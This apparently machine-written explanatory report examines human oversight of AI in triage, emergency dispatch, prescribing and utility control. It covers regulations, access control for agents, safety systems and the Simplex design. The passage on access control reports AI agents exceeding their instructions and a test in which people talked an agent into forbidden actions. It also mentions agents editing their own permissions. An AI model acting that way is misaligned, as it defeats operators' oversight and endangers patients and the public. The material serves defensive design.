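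The Utah Department of Commerce requires another company's renewal software, Legion's, to agree with a doctor on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which the doctor reviews in advance, and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which a doctor reviews afterwards. So the software may differ from the doctor at most four times in the first stage and nine in the second. It must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or a severe side effect.

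Agreement with doctors is an imperfect test because it can show that software matches a doctor but not that it does better, as the JAMA essay predicts it will. A doctor who sees the software's answer first may also agree too readily. And 1,250 requests are too few to measure rare errors reliably. If the software made no dangerous mistakes in all of them, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, by the usual 95% standard. That rate might be tolerable for renewals, because the patient has taken the drug before and a pharmacist sees the order. A triage system with the same error rate would make about 240 dangerous mistakes a year in a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients annually.

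In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They complained that nobody had consulted the board and warned that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that the pilot was still in its first phase and a doctor was checking every renewal. That answers the safety concern only for the first phase. However, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the arrangement at any time for any reason. The agreement lasts 12 months and requires monthly reports of how often doctors agree with the software.

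In October 2026 Utah went further and authorised a one-year programme in which AI can write first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (2026) said the programme would run without direct human oversight, while KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case. Both could be right if this programme also starts with full review and relaxes it later.

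The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) floated a related idea in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which was open for comment until 19 October. One proposal is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with laboratory benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA would also weigh how much harm a wrong output could do against how independently the device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* says the scale of independence runs from purely informational outputs, such as a risk score, to fully autonomous action. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to any of these proposals.

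An emergency centre could adapt the staged method by first running software silently alongside its dispatchers and comparing both sets of decisions with what happened to the callers. It would then let the software act only on the types of call where it had done better than the dispatchers.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Performance in triage is hard to measure because there is often no right answer to measure against. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took up this problem with a research programme called In the Moment. When it launched the programme, DARPA (2022) gave the example of two experienced commanders who face the same situation and choose differently. According to the programme's call for proposals, which HigherGov reproduces, conventional "ground truth" is impossible in such cases because people disagree too much about the right answer.

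In the Moment therefore measures whether people would hand the decision over. Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, describes the trust the programme studies as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The hypothesis is that medics will delegate more readily to a machine that shares their priorities.

Researchers give a medic a set of dilemmas and score the answers on several attributes. These include "merit focus" (how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened), how strongly the medic favours members of the same unit, and whether the medic stays with current patients or looks for more. The researchers then set an AI to match those scores. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version in which a language model rates how strongly each available option expresses each attribute, and a program uses simple arithmetic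 to select the option closest to the medic's scores. If a medic scored 0.8 on merit focus and two options rated 0.2 and 0.9, the program would select the second. The medic then reviews the decisions of several such systems, rates how far each deserves trust, and chooses between them.

The adjustment can change who gets treated first. In a scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. An unadjusted model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. With the target set to a high value for "moral desert", the model treated the other person first, on the grounds of that person's greater "moral merit".

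The fullest results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation covering 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. When they had to choose between an AI matched to their own priorities and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched AI 85% of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first. Trust ratings were weakly correlated with similarity (about 0.2). A pilot study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), found a similar effect in 263 civilians with no medical training.

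The medics were choosing between two machines, so the 85% doesn't show that they would rather delegate to an AI than delegate to a colleague or decide for themselves. British trials in October 2025 came closer to a blind test, because participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the trials in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* but reports no results.

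The American evaluation also did not measure whether patients would survive more often. A medic may trust a machine because it shares the medic's bias. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment, so an AI that copied a medic's preference for comrades could score well and still break the law. Before anyone used this method in the field, a commander or legislator would have to decide which priorities a medic may pass on to the machine.

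The method partly addresses the fear that nobody will be responsible. If a named medic's priorities set the target, investigators can trace a decision back to that person, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require for meaningful human control. But the medic would have to understand what the settings imply, which isn't obvious from a score of 0.8 for merit focus.

The second phase began in April 2025. According to Kitware, it extends the work to cybersecurity and aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which no person approves or supervises each decision. Smith and colleagues argue that such systems are urgently needed where decisions take seconds and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. The same argument justifies the grid relay, but it applies to only part of battlefield triage. McVay and colleagues list "emergency back-up" for medics among possible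 future uses. That use is easier to defend because there may be no medic available.

### From relays to general-purpose agents

Someone who accepts automatic devices such as defibrillators and train brakes could still think them a poor precedent for a language-model agent. A relay responds to a few electrical measurements, whereas generative systems accept open-ended requests and can answer similar ones differently, as HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes, and their performance can change as developers update them. A hospital may not know about a change, because many products run on a general model that another company maintains. Katten, a law firm, reports that the FDA's paper discusses monitoring that underlying model as well as the product. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so one fault could cause the same mistake in hundreds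 of call centres on the same night, whereas a dispatcher's bad habit endangers only the callers on that dispatcher's shift.

Advocates can reply that people are general-purpose too. Nobody can inspect a surgeon's reasoning as an engineer inspects a relay, so hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice and a record of results. The comparison helps only up to a point, because AI can pass a hard test and then fail on a case that a student would get right. Examiners can assume that a surgeon who passes a hard test will also handle simple cases, since human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways.

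A better reply is to restrict what the agent can do without restricting its reasoning, as New Orleans does with its crash agent. A utility could let an agent propose any pump speed while a separate controller rejects any speed outside the range engineers have tested. The utility could also freeze the version it tested and withdraw the agent's authority whenever the supplier changes the model.

Limiting a machine to a set of permitted actions works when each action is tolerable even at the wrong moment. Triage doesn't meet that condition. A program with four permitted outputs can still put a patient with internal bleeding in the least urgent group, and the hospital can't remove that output because most patients placed in that group belong there. The hospital could require a nurse to approve the riskier choice, which is any reduction in a patient's urgency, as with refusals to send an ambulance.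 The remaining risk would be to patients whose urgency the program wrongly lowers and the nurse fails to raise again.

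## The case for requiring human oversight, and what the rules demand

Most rules in force or on the way fall between the two positions. They let a machine advise, and sometimes act, as long as a competent person can approve, override or stop it.

### What a supervisor is supposed to add

Supporters of human oversight expect machines and humans to fail on different cases. A dispatcher may know that the bridge on the fastest route is closed, and a plant operator may know that a sensor has read high since Tuesday's repair. More computing power will not supply these facts if the software's records lack them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* recounts that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose AI principles date from 2019, also saw oversight as a guard against misuse and uses that the designers never intended.

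Supervision also keeps people in practice, which matters even if the system rarely makes mistakes. Operators who last ran a plant by hand three years ago will struggle when the model goes offline during a storm.

A supervisor can make things worse, however, by reversing decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and *w* the share of the machine's correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly reverses. If every error does equal harm, supervision helps only when:

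*e × c > (1 − e) × w*

Suppose a machine gets 20 of every 10,000 decisions wrong and its supervisor corrects half of them. To do more good than harm, the supervisor must spoil fewer than ten of the 9,980 correct decisions, or about one in 1,000. If the machine got 200 wrong and the supervisor still corrected half, the supervisor could spoil up to 100 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or one in 98, without doing net harm. The required standard of supervision therefore rises as machines improve, which is the strongest point in the JAMA essay's case for autonomous medicine.

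Errors rarely do equal harm, though. An unnecessary ambulance journey usually does less harm than a refused ambulance, so a supervisor who may only raise a patient's urgency can be wrong far more often and still save lives. Experiments are needed to find out whether real supervisors catch anything close to half of a machine's errors.

### Which rules bind and which advise

| Rule | What it covers | Force in December 2026 |
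|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | "High-risk" AI, including emergency dispatch, triage and some utility equipment | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Which systems count as high-risk | Advice, published as a draft in May 2026 |
| EU and UK data protection law | Significant decisions about a person that a machine makes alone | Binding |
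| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Power, water, transport and other physical systems | Voluntary advice |
| EMTALA, the US emergency treatment law | Screening and transfer of emergency patients | Binding |
| US law on decision-support software | Which medical software the FDA regulates | Binding, but the FDA's guidance on how it reads the law is advice |
| State laws in California, Texas and Illinois | Insurers' refusals of care, and therapy | Binding in those states |

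### What Europe counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. None is specific to triage, dispatch or utilities. In those settings, the Act imposes duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Point 5(d) of the annex covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical crews, prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. Point 2 covers AI used as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

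Adding a human approver does not take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's purpose, and that human oversight is a duty that follows from that classification. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker judge how severe the situation is, and another that flags life-threatening calls in a queue but leaves every decision to a person.

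A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk and either does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task or meets one of two similar conditions. Software that profiles people never qualifies. The Commission would exempt a display that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, as long as it doesn't rank the casualties.

Point 5(d) does not cover software that only transcribes a call on a bad line and picks out key words, but it does cover software that uses key words to help classify the call. The keyword alerts in Hamilton County, Tennessee, would be close to the boundary between the two if a European centre used them. The New Orleans crash agent would probably be high-risk, since it sorts emergency calls into repeats and possible new incidents.

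For utilities, the test is whether the AI is a safety component. An amendment in July 2026 narrowed that term to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify. A controller that adjusts pump speeds to save electricity might therefore fall outside the definition, unless its failure could let the pressure drop far enough to draw dirty water into the pipes. An engineer would have to determine whether that could happen before a lawyer could classify the system.

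The Commission's draft would further narrow the category to systems used by operators that a member state has formally identified as critical entities. A small waterworks that is not on its country's list could run the same software as a large listed one without any of the Act's high-risk duties. The draft also excludes safety components in nuclear power production, because other law covers them.

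Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, and so is a tool that translates between a transport control centre and its drivers, yet a tool that transcribes garbled emergency calls is not. Software that predicts when parts will wear out may or may not be high-risk, depending partly on whether other equipment would prevent the accident. The Commission would take such backups into account in general, so a utility that installs an independent safety system may also reduce its legal burden. This incentive is sensible as long as the backup is independent.

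### Oversight without approving every action

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
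- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to approve each action before it happens. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Legislators did not extend this requirement to ambulances or triage.

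A human on the loop can therefore satisfy Article 14. A system that acts with nobody watching, like the New Orleans crash agent, is harder to reconcile with the article. A European centre using such an agent the same way would need someone able to oversee it during use. Since the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, the centre might argue that a shift manager who can switch the agent off is enough for such a narrow task. No court has yet had to decide this.

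The stop button is a problem where stopping is itself dangerous, as on an emergency line or a power grid. The provider would have to arrange for something else to take over, such as a queue for human call-takers or a fixed-rule relay. Nobody could react in time to override an AI that sheds load within a second, so oversight would have to mean choosing its settings in advance and being able to take it out of service.

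Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 sets no numerical requirements. It does not limit how many conversations one person may supervise at once, or set the share of errors a supervisor must catch. A centre could put one tired supervisor in charge of thirty AI calls and argue that it had complied. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft European standard on human oversight in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took comments until 7 October.

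### Duties on hospitals, dispatch centres and utilities

Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals and dispatch centres, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as training, because a junior nurse who can spot a bad score but needs a consultant's permission to change it cannot really override the system.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. A dispatch centre that has let its staffing fall because the software was working well would find it hard to suspend the system.

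They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. A disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The British power cut of August 2019 would probably not have met that test, because the network companies reconnected everyone within 45 minutes. Any resulting injury could still have made it reportable.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system from Annex III will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who might suffer harm and how people will oversee the system. Systems listed under the annex's infrastructure entry are exempt, so an ambulance service has to do the assessment but a water company does not.

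Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that such a system makes or assists decisions about them, but it doesn't specify when they must be told. Reading a notice to a caller whose partner has stopped breathing would delay urgent help, so emergency services will presumably look for another way to inform people.

### The new dates

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were postponed by a package of amendments that took effect a week earlier, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the recitals, the legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

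The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Emergency triage software falls under the earlier date if it only orders the queue without assessing anyone clinically. If it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, the later date applies, although medical device law covers it in the meantime.

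Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. A private hospital that keeps its 2026 software unchanged might never have to comply. The exemption gives organisations a reason not to update old models. An unchanged model is easier to test, but it may become less accurate as patients and treatments change.

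Public authorities, which run most of Europe's emergency services, do not get that permanent exemption. The Act seems to give them until 2 August 2030 only for high-risk systems already on the market, because the date appears in a paragraph about those systems. The law firm Cooley, however, lists it as the new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities' use. On the narrower reading, a public dispatch centre that installed its software in 2026 has until August 2030, while one that buys a new system in 2028 must comply from the first day.

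Two other sets of European rules already apply. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required new chatbots to disclose that they are machines, as Cooley notes. Data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them significantly. Refusing someone an ambulance would surely qualify. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Schufa, that a score can count as such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. A hospital may therefore gain little legal protection from a nurse who approves every score without checking it. The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

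### Government advice on physical equipment

In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued the most specific advice for utilities, together with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and advised operators to limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop. Separate guidance on AI agents followed in May 2026.

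The agencies accepted some uses of AI near the machinery, such as small predictive models that run on a plant's local controllers and might balance loads or help keep the plant in a known safe state. They expected language models to work mostly in the business offices, on data copied out of the plant. They urged caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If a model changes a plant's control logic, the operator should build in points where a person steps in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a second sensor.

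Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. For example, a waterworks might let a model set the chlorine dose but switch back to a conventional controller whenever the measured chlorine level leaves a fixed range. The guidance lets each operator choose its own thresholds. It also warns that staff who rely on AI lose manual skills, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

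The agencies' stated reasons are practical. They warn about language models under the heading of reliability, alongside the risk that a model will invent a plausible but false answer. They give safety and delay as reasons for limiting active control, since AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing. Even the sentence that sounds more like a principle, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", comes with the explanation that people build the tools that keep plants safe, and that AI tools are no different. If a model proved reliable and fast enough, someone who accepts this reasoning would have to reconsider, but someone who shares Weizenbaum's view would not.

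Nobody can fine a utility merely for ignoring this advice. The United States does have binding rules about people in control rooms, but they were not written with AI in mind. Mandatory reliability standards require certified operators at the desks that run the North American bulk power grid, while separate standards require automatic load shedding, which acts without those operators. Federal guidelines from 1999 direct states to certify everyone at a waterworks who makes process decisions affecting public health. They do not specify whether software could make such a decision under a certified operator's supervision.

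### Who may examine an emergency patient

Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) in 1986 to stop hospitals from turning away patients who could not pay. It applies to almost every American hospital with an emergency department. The hospital must give anyone who arrives and asks for care an appropriate medical screening examination to find out whether they have an emergency condition. If they do, the hospital must stabilise them or arrange a proper transfer.

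Under federal regulations, the examination must be conducted by an individual whom the hospital's bylaws or rules recognise as qualified. That can be a doctor or, where state law allows, a nurse or physician assistant. The wording implies a human, although its drafters did not have software in mind. A hospital that let an AI system examine patients and send some home would be taking a large legal risk.

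Federal officials have long told hospitals that triage only decides the order in which patients are seen and does not count as the screening examination. EMTALA therefore doesn't prevent a hospital from letting software rank the waiting room, as long as everyone in it still gets examined. But a badly ranked patient may give up and leave, or collapse, before anyone qualified has seen them.

EMTALA is stricter about moving an unstable patient to another hospital. Unless the patient requests the transfer in writing, a doctor must certify that the expected medical benefits outweigh the risks. If no doctor is present, another qualified person may sign after consulting a doctor, who must agree and later countersign. This is one of the few binding rules that require a named person to approve a specific emergency decision. It closely matches what supporters of reserved decisions want, because the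 signature identifies who weighed the risks. These duties don't apply to a 911 centre deciding whether to send an ambulance, since EMTALA mainly covers patients who have come to a hospital.

### Software for urgent decisions

Real human review can exempt software from FDA regulation. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decision by offering recommendations. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

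The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and relaxed it in places. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. Urgent decisions remain a problem because a clinician who must act at once has no time to examine the software's reasoning. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that detects signs of a stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm was a device, even though a clinician would respond to the alarm.

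This reasoning makes triage software a likely candidate for regulation, since a triage nurse has only a few minutes per patient. Human review can keep a product unregulated in the United States, but only if the reviewer could meaningfully check the output, whereas in the EU it doesn't affect whether a dispatch tool is high-risk. The American test addresses automation bias more directly, but it depends on how the maker intends clinicians to use the product, and a hospital can be much busier than the maker expected.

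The manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device needs FDA authorisation, based on evidence that the product is safe and effective for its intended use. Device status does not oblige anyone to keep a human in the loop. An implanted defibrillator, for example, is a device that delivers shocks without waiting for human approval.

### States that reserve refusals for clinicians

Several American states have gone further and reserved particular decisions for licensed people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that judgment. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 that bars companies that review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. That year, Illinois banned AI from making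 therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients, but licensed therapists may use it for support work.

The California and Texas laws restrict refusals by software but leave it much freer to approve, which resembles the idea of letting software send ambulances but not refuse them. A wrongful refusal by an insurer can leave a patient without care, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs money. In dispatch, a wrongful approval is more serious because it ties up a crew.

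None of the three laws was written for hospital triage or 911 dispatch. In hospitals, the main state-level barrier to AI acting alone is the older, more general rule that only licence holders may practise medicine or nursing. A state can relax that rule for a particular company, as Utah did for prescription renewals. The barrier is even weaker in dispatch centres, because call-takers generally do not hold a medical or nursing licence.

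## How permission limits are built and enforced

A law can reserve an action for people, but a machine with access to the right equipment can still take that action unless something outside the machine blocks it. An AI system that runs physical equipment therefore needs methods from both computer security and process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with reactors, boilers and trains. Computer security methods control which commands a program can issue, and process safety methods can keep a bad command from causing an accident.

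Suppose a utility wants an AI agent to switch its feeders, the power lines that each run from a substation to a few thousand customers. On a hot evening the agent could move customers from an overloaded feeder to one with spare capacity, or cut a feeder off to save a transformer. One of the feeders supplies a dialysis clinic. A real utility would face the same choices about what to let the agent do.

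### Access control for agents

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A utility that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent cut off customers. If it let an agent do this anyway, it would need the controls the agencies recommend even more.

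The agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the utility should keep a register of approved agents so that its systems can block any others. If the agent logged in through an operator's account, it would have all of that operator's permissions, and the log would record its actions under the operator's name.

Least privilege means giving the agent the minimum access that its task requires. The feeder agent has to read loads and send commands to certain switches, but it does not need access to customers' bills or the settings of protective relays. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this minimum depends on how the agent does the task. The agent could relieve a transformer by moving load between feeders or by turning down the air conditioning in thousands of homes. Even the minimum permissions for the second plan would grant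 far more access than the first plan needs.

The agencies warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up, because a permission granted then stays in force after circumstances have changed. They recommend a central checkpoint that approves or denies every request. For example, if a repair crew starts work on feeder 6 at 10 a.m., a permission the agent obtained at 8 a.m. should no longer let it switch that feeder.

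An allow list names what the agent may do and blocks everything else, whereas a deny list names what it may not do and permits everything else. An allow list is the safer basis for a feeder agent because it blocks any action the engineers forgot to consider. Deny lists are still useful for absolute bans. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies the deny rules first, then the allow rules, and sends any action that neither covers to a person. In that order, a general permission to operate switches can't override a ban on one particular switch.

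The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and they would forbid an agent to hand a task to another agent without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, which can be hard to guarantee. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking. Any write elsewhere in the user's home directory needs approval, because an ordinary-looking edit could alter the agent's own permission settings. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further and keeps the rules and keys on a separate system, where the agent has no credentials to read or rewrite them.

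Notices from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) record AI agents going beyond their instructions in 2026, so a limit must not depend on the model obeying it. A live test in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives some idea of how much enforcement outside the model can help. People tried to talk an AI agent into actions it should not have taken, with a $5,000 bounty on offer. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy that left most of the resistance to the model. Under a restrictive policy that software checked before every action, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts.

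A policy that blocked every action would score zero too, so a utility would also need to know how many legitimate commands got through. Even if the attempts were independent, 879 failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about one in 290.

A software limit also works only if the code enforces it correctly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed systems for controlling agents and found that many have rules written in a formal language but none has a proof that it enforces them correctly. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), Resham Joshi wrote a 30-item checklist for programs that run AI agents and applied it to one Joshi had built. The program met 11 items, failed 14 and was not tested on 5. One of the failures concerned the order in which permission rules apply. This was one developer's assessment of one desktop product, but it suggests that even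 a careful developer can believe a limit works when testing would show that it doesn't.

### Gaps between the policy and the controls

Each control can work correctly while the system as a whole permits something that nobody approved. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. If the system turns this into a credential that means "may send mail", the mail server will check the credential, find it valid and deliver the message to anyone. They express the requirement as a relation between two sets:

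*effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy allows*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set must also be in the second. The controls must therefore never be looser than the policy. They may be stricter, though that would block some useful work. For the feeder agent, a policy of "may switch any feeder except the clinic's" would fail this test if the credential allowed the agent to operate any switch at the substation, because the agent could then switch the clinic's feeder too.

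Limits that several agents share cause a different problem. Suppose the utility will tolerate only one feeder being off at a time, and it lets each of two agents cut off one feeder. Both agents can obey their own limit and still leave two districts without power. Zhou and Zhang would have each agent reserve its share of the common limit before acting. Checking what is left of the limit and reserving a share would be one indivisible step, so two agents couldn't both claim the last share.

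Lost messages complicate the count of feeders that are off. If the agent sends a command to open a switch and gets no reply, the switch may or may not have opened. Withdrawing the agent's permission would prevent a second attempt but wouldn't show whether the first one worked. Until someone finds out, the utility should count that feeder as off.

### Equipment that limits the damage

Access control can stop an agent from sending a forbidden command, but a permitted command can still be a bad one. Process safety engineers assume that the main control system will sometimes be wrong.

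The simplest protection is an interlock, which blocks an action unless some condition holds. In a substation, one interlock prevents a breaker from closing while the line beyond it is connected to earth for a repair crew's safety. It blocks a mistaken command in the same way whether the command comes from a human operator or an AI.

A rate limit caps how fast or how often something can happen, which gives people time to notice a mistake. *aiAuthZ*, for example, counts an agent's calls to each tool over a fixed period and denies any above the limit. But if the count resets on the hour, an agent limited to four switching operations an hour could make four at 5:59 and four more at 6:00. A utility can prevent such bursts by counting the operations in the previous 60 minutes instead.

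Dangerous processes usually also have an independent safety system. The Norwegian engineer Marvin Rausand describes its three parts in a set of lecture slides: sensors that detect trouble, a logic unit that determines whether a limit has been crossed, and devices such as valves or brakes that act. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts the functions of such systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they may fail. The figures below come from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*.

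| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

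For a function that is rarely needed, the arithmetic is simple:

*accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the safety system fails*

Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise too far once every ten years, and a SIL 2 safety system fails one time in 200. An accident should then happen about once in 2,000 years. If the plant replaces the controller with an AI that makes the same mistake once a year, an accident should happen about once in 200 years with the same safety system. A good safety system makes an unreliable controller more tolerable, but the accident rate still depends on how reliable the controller is.

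The multiplication is also valid only if the controller and the safety system fail independently. If both read the same pressure gauge and it sticks, the AI will keep adding steam and the safety system will not detect the problem. Rausand therefore requires a protective layer to share no potential cause of failure with the others, which in practice means separate sensors, power supplies and software.

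Adding a second copy of the same AI would do little to meet that requirement. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. The same worry applies to the six agencies' suggestion that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions. If those agents all run on the same model, they may all approve the same mistake.

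Engineers would struggle to justify using a learned model as the safety system through testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, the threshold for SIL 4, they would have to test it on about 30,000 realistic emergencies without a single failure. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 100, the threshold for SIL 2, would still take about 300. Simulators can generate that many tests, but only for emergencies that someone has thought to simulate. In December 2025, American, Australian and other agencies advised keeping language models out of safety decisions, which is consistent with these figures.

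### A simple controller in reserve

A conventional safety system usually protects people by shutting the process down. The Simplex design keeps it running under simpler control. *GURU* credits the design to Sha (2001) and lists later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to try out complicated new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three components:

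1. A high-performance controller, which may be an AI, runs the process in normal conditions. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A safe controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, waits in reserve.
3. A monitor watches the process and hands control to the safe controller before the process reaches a point from which that controller could no longer rescue it.

The monitor has to switch well before the actual danger. Take a water tank that overflows at 5 metres, with an AI controlling the inlet valve and a reserve controller that simply closes it. The tank can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks the level every minute, the valve takes four minutes to close, and the level sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres. To be safe, the engineers assume that water keeps entering at full speed until the valve has closed completely:

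*switching level = overflow level − fastest rise × (time between checks + closing time) − sensor error*

That gives 5 − 0.02 × (1 + 4) − 0.05 = 4.85 metres, so the AI can use all but the top 15 centimetres of the tank. If the valve took 24 minutes to close, the switching level would be 4.45 metres. How much the AI is allowed to do therefore depends on how good the backup is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes this as a general limit of Simplex. Its remedy, developed for mobile robots, is to keep several safe controllers in reserve and calculate during operation which of them could recover from the current situation. A monitor that couldn't do this would always have to use worst-case assumptions.

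Simplex suits AI because it does not require anyone to understand the model. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex, which works with controllers whose internals are unavailable, as they would be for a utility that rents a model from another company. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach as a complement to testing for systems too complex to verify completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier version that lets the safe controller pass some information to the complex one to reduce needless switches to the backup. The information goes only one way, so the complex controller's errors can't spread to the safe one.

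The design is much harder to apply to triage. A tank has a level that the monitor can measure and a reserve controller whose effects engineers can predict. In triage, no instrument measures how close the system is to making a wrong decision about a patient in the waiting room. The obvious reserve controller is a nurse, whose decisions are harder to predict and who may be busy. A hospital could build a partial version in which fixed rules on blood pressure or oxygen override a low urgency rating, but the rules would protect only patients whose vital signs had already changed.

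### When and how to ask a person

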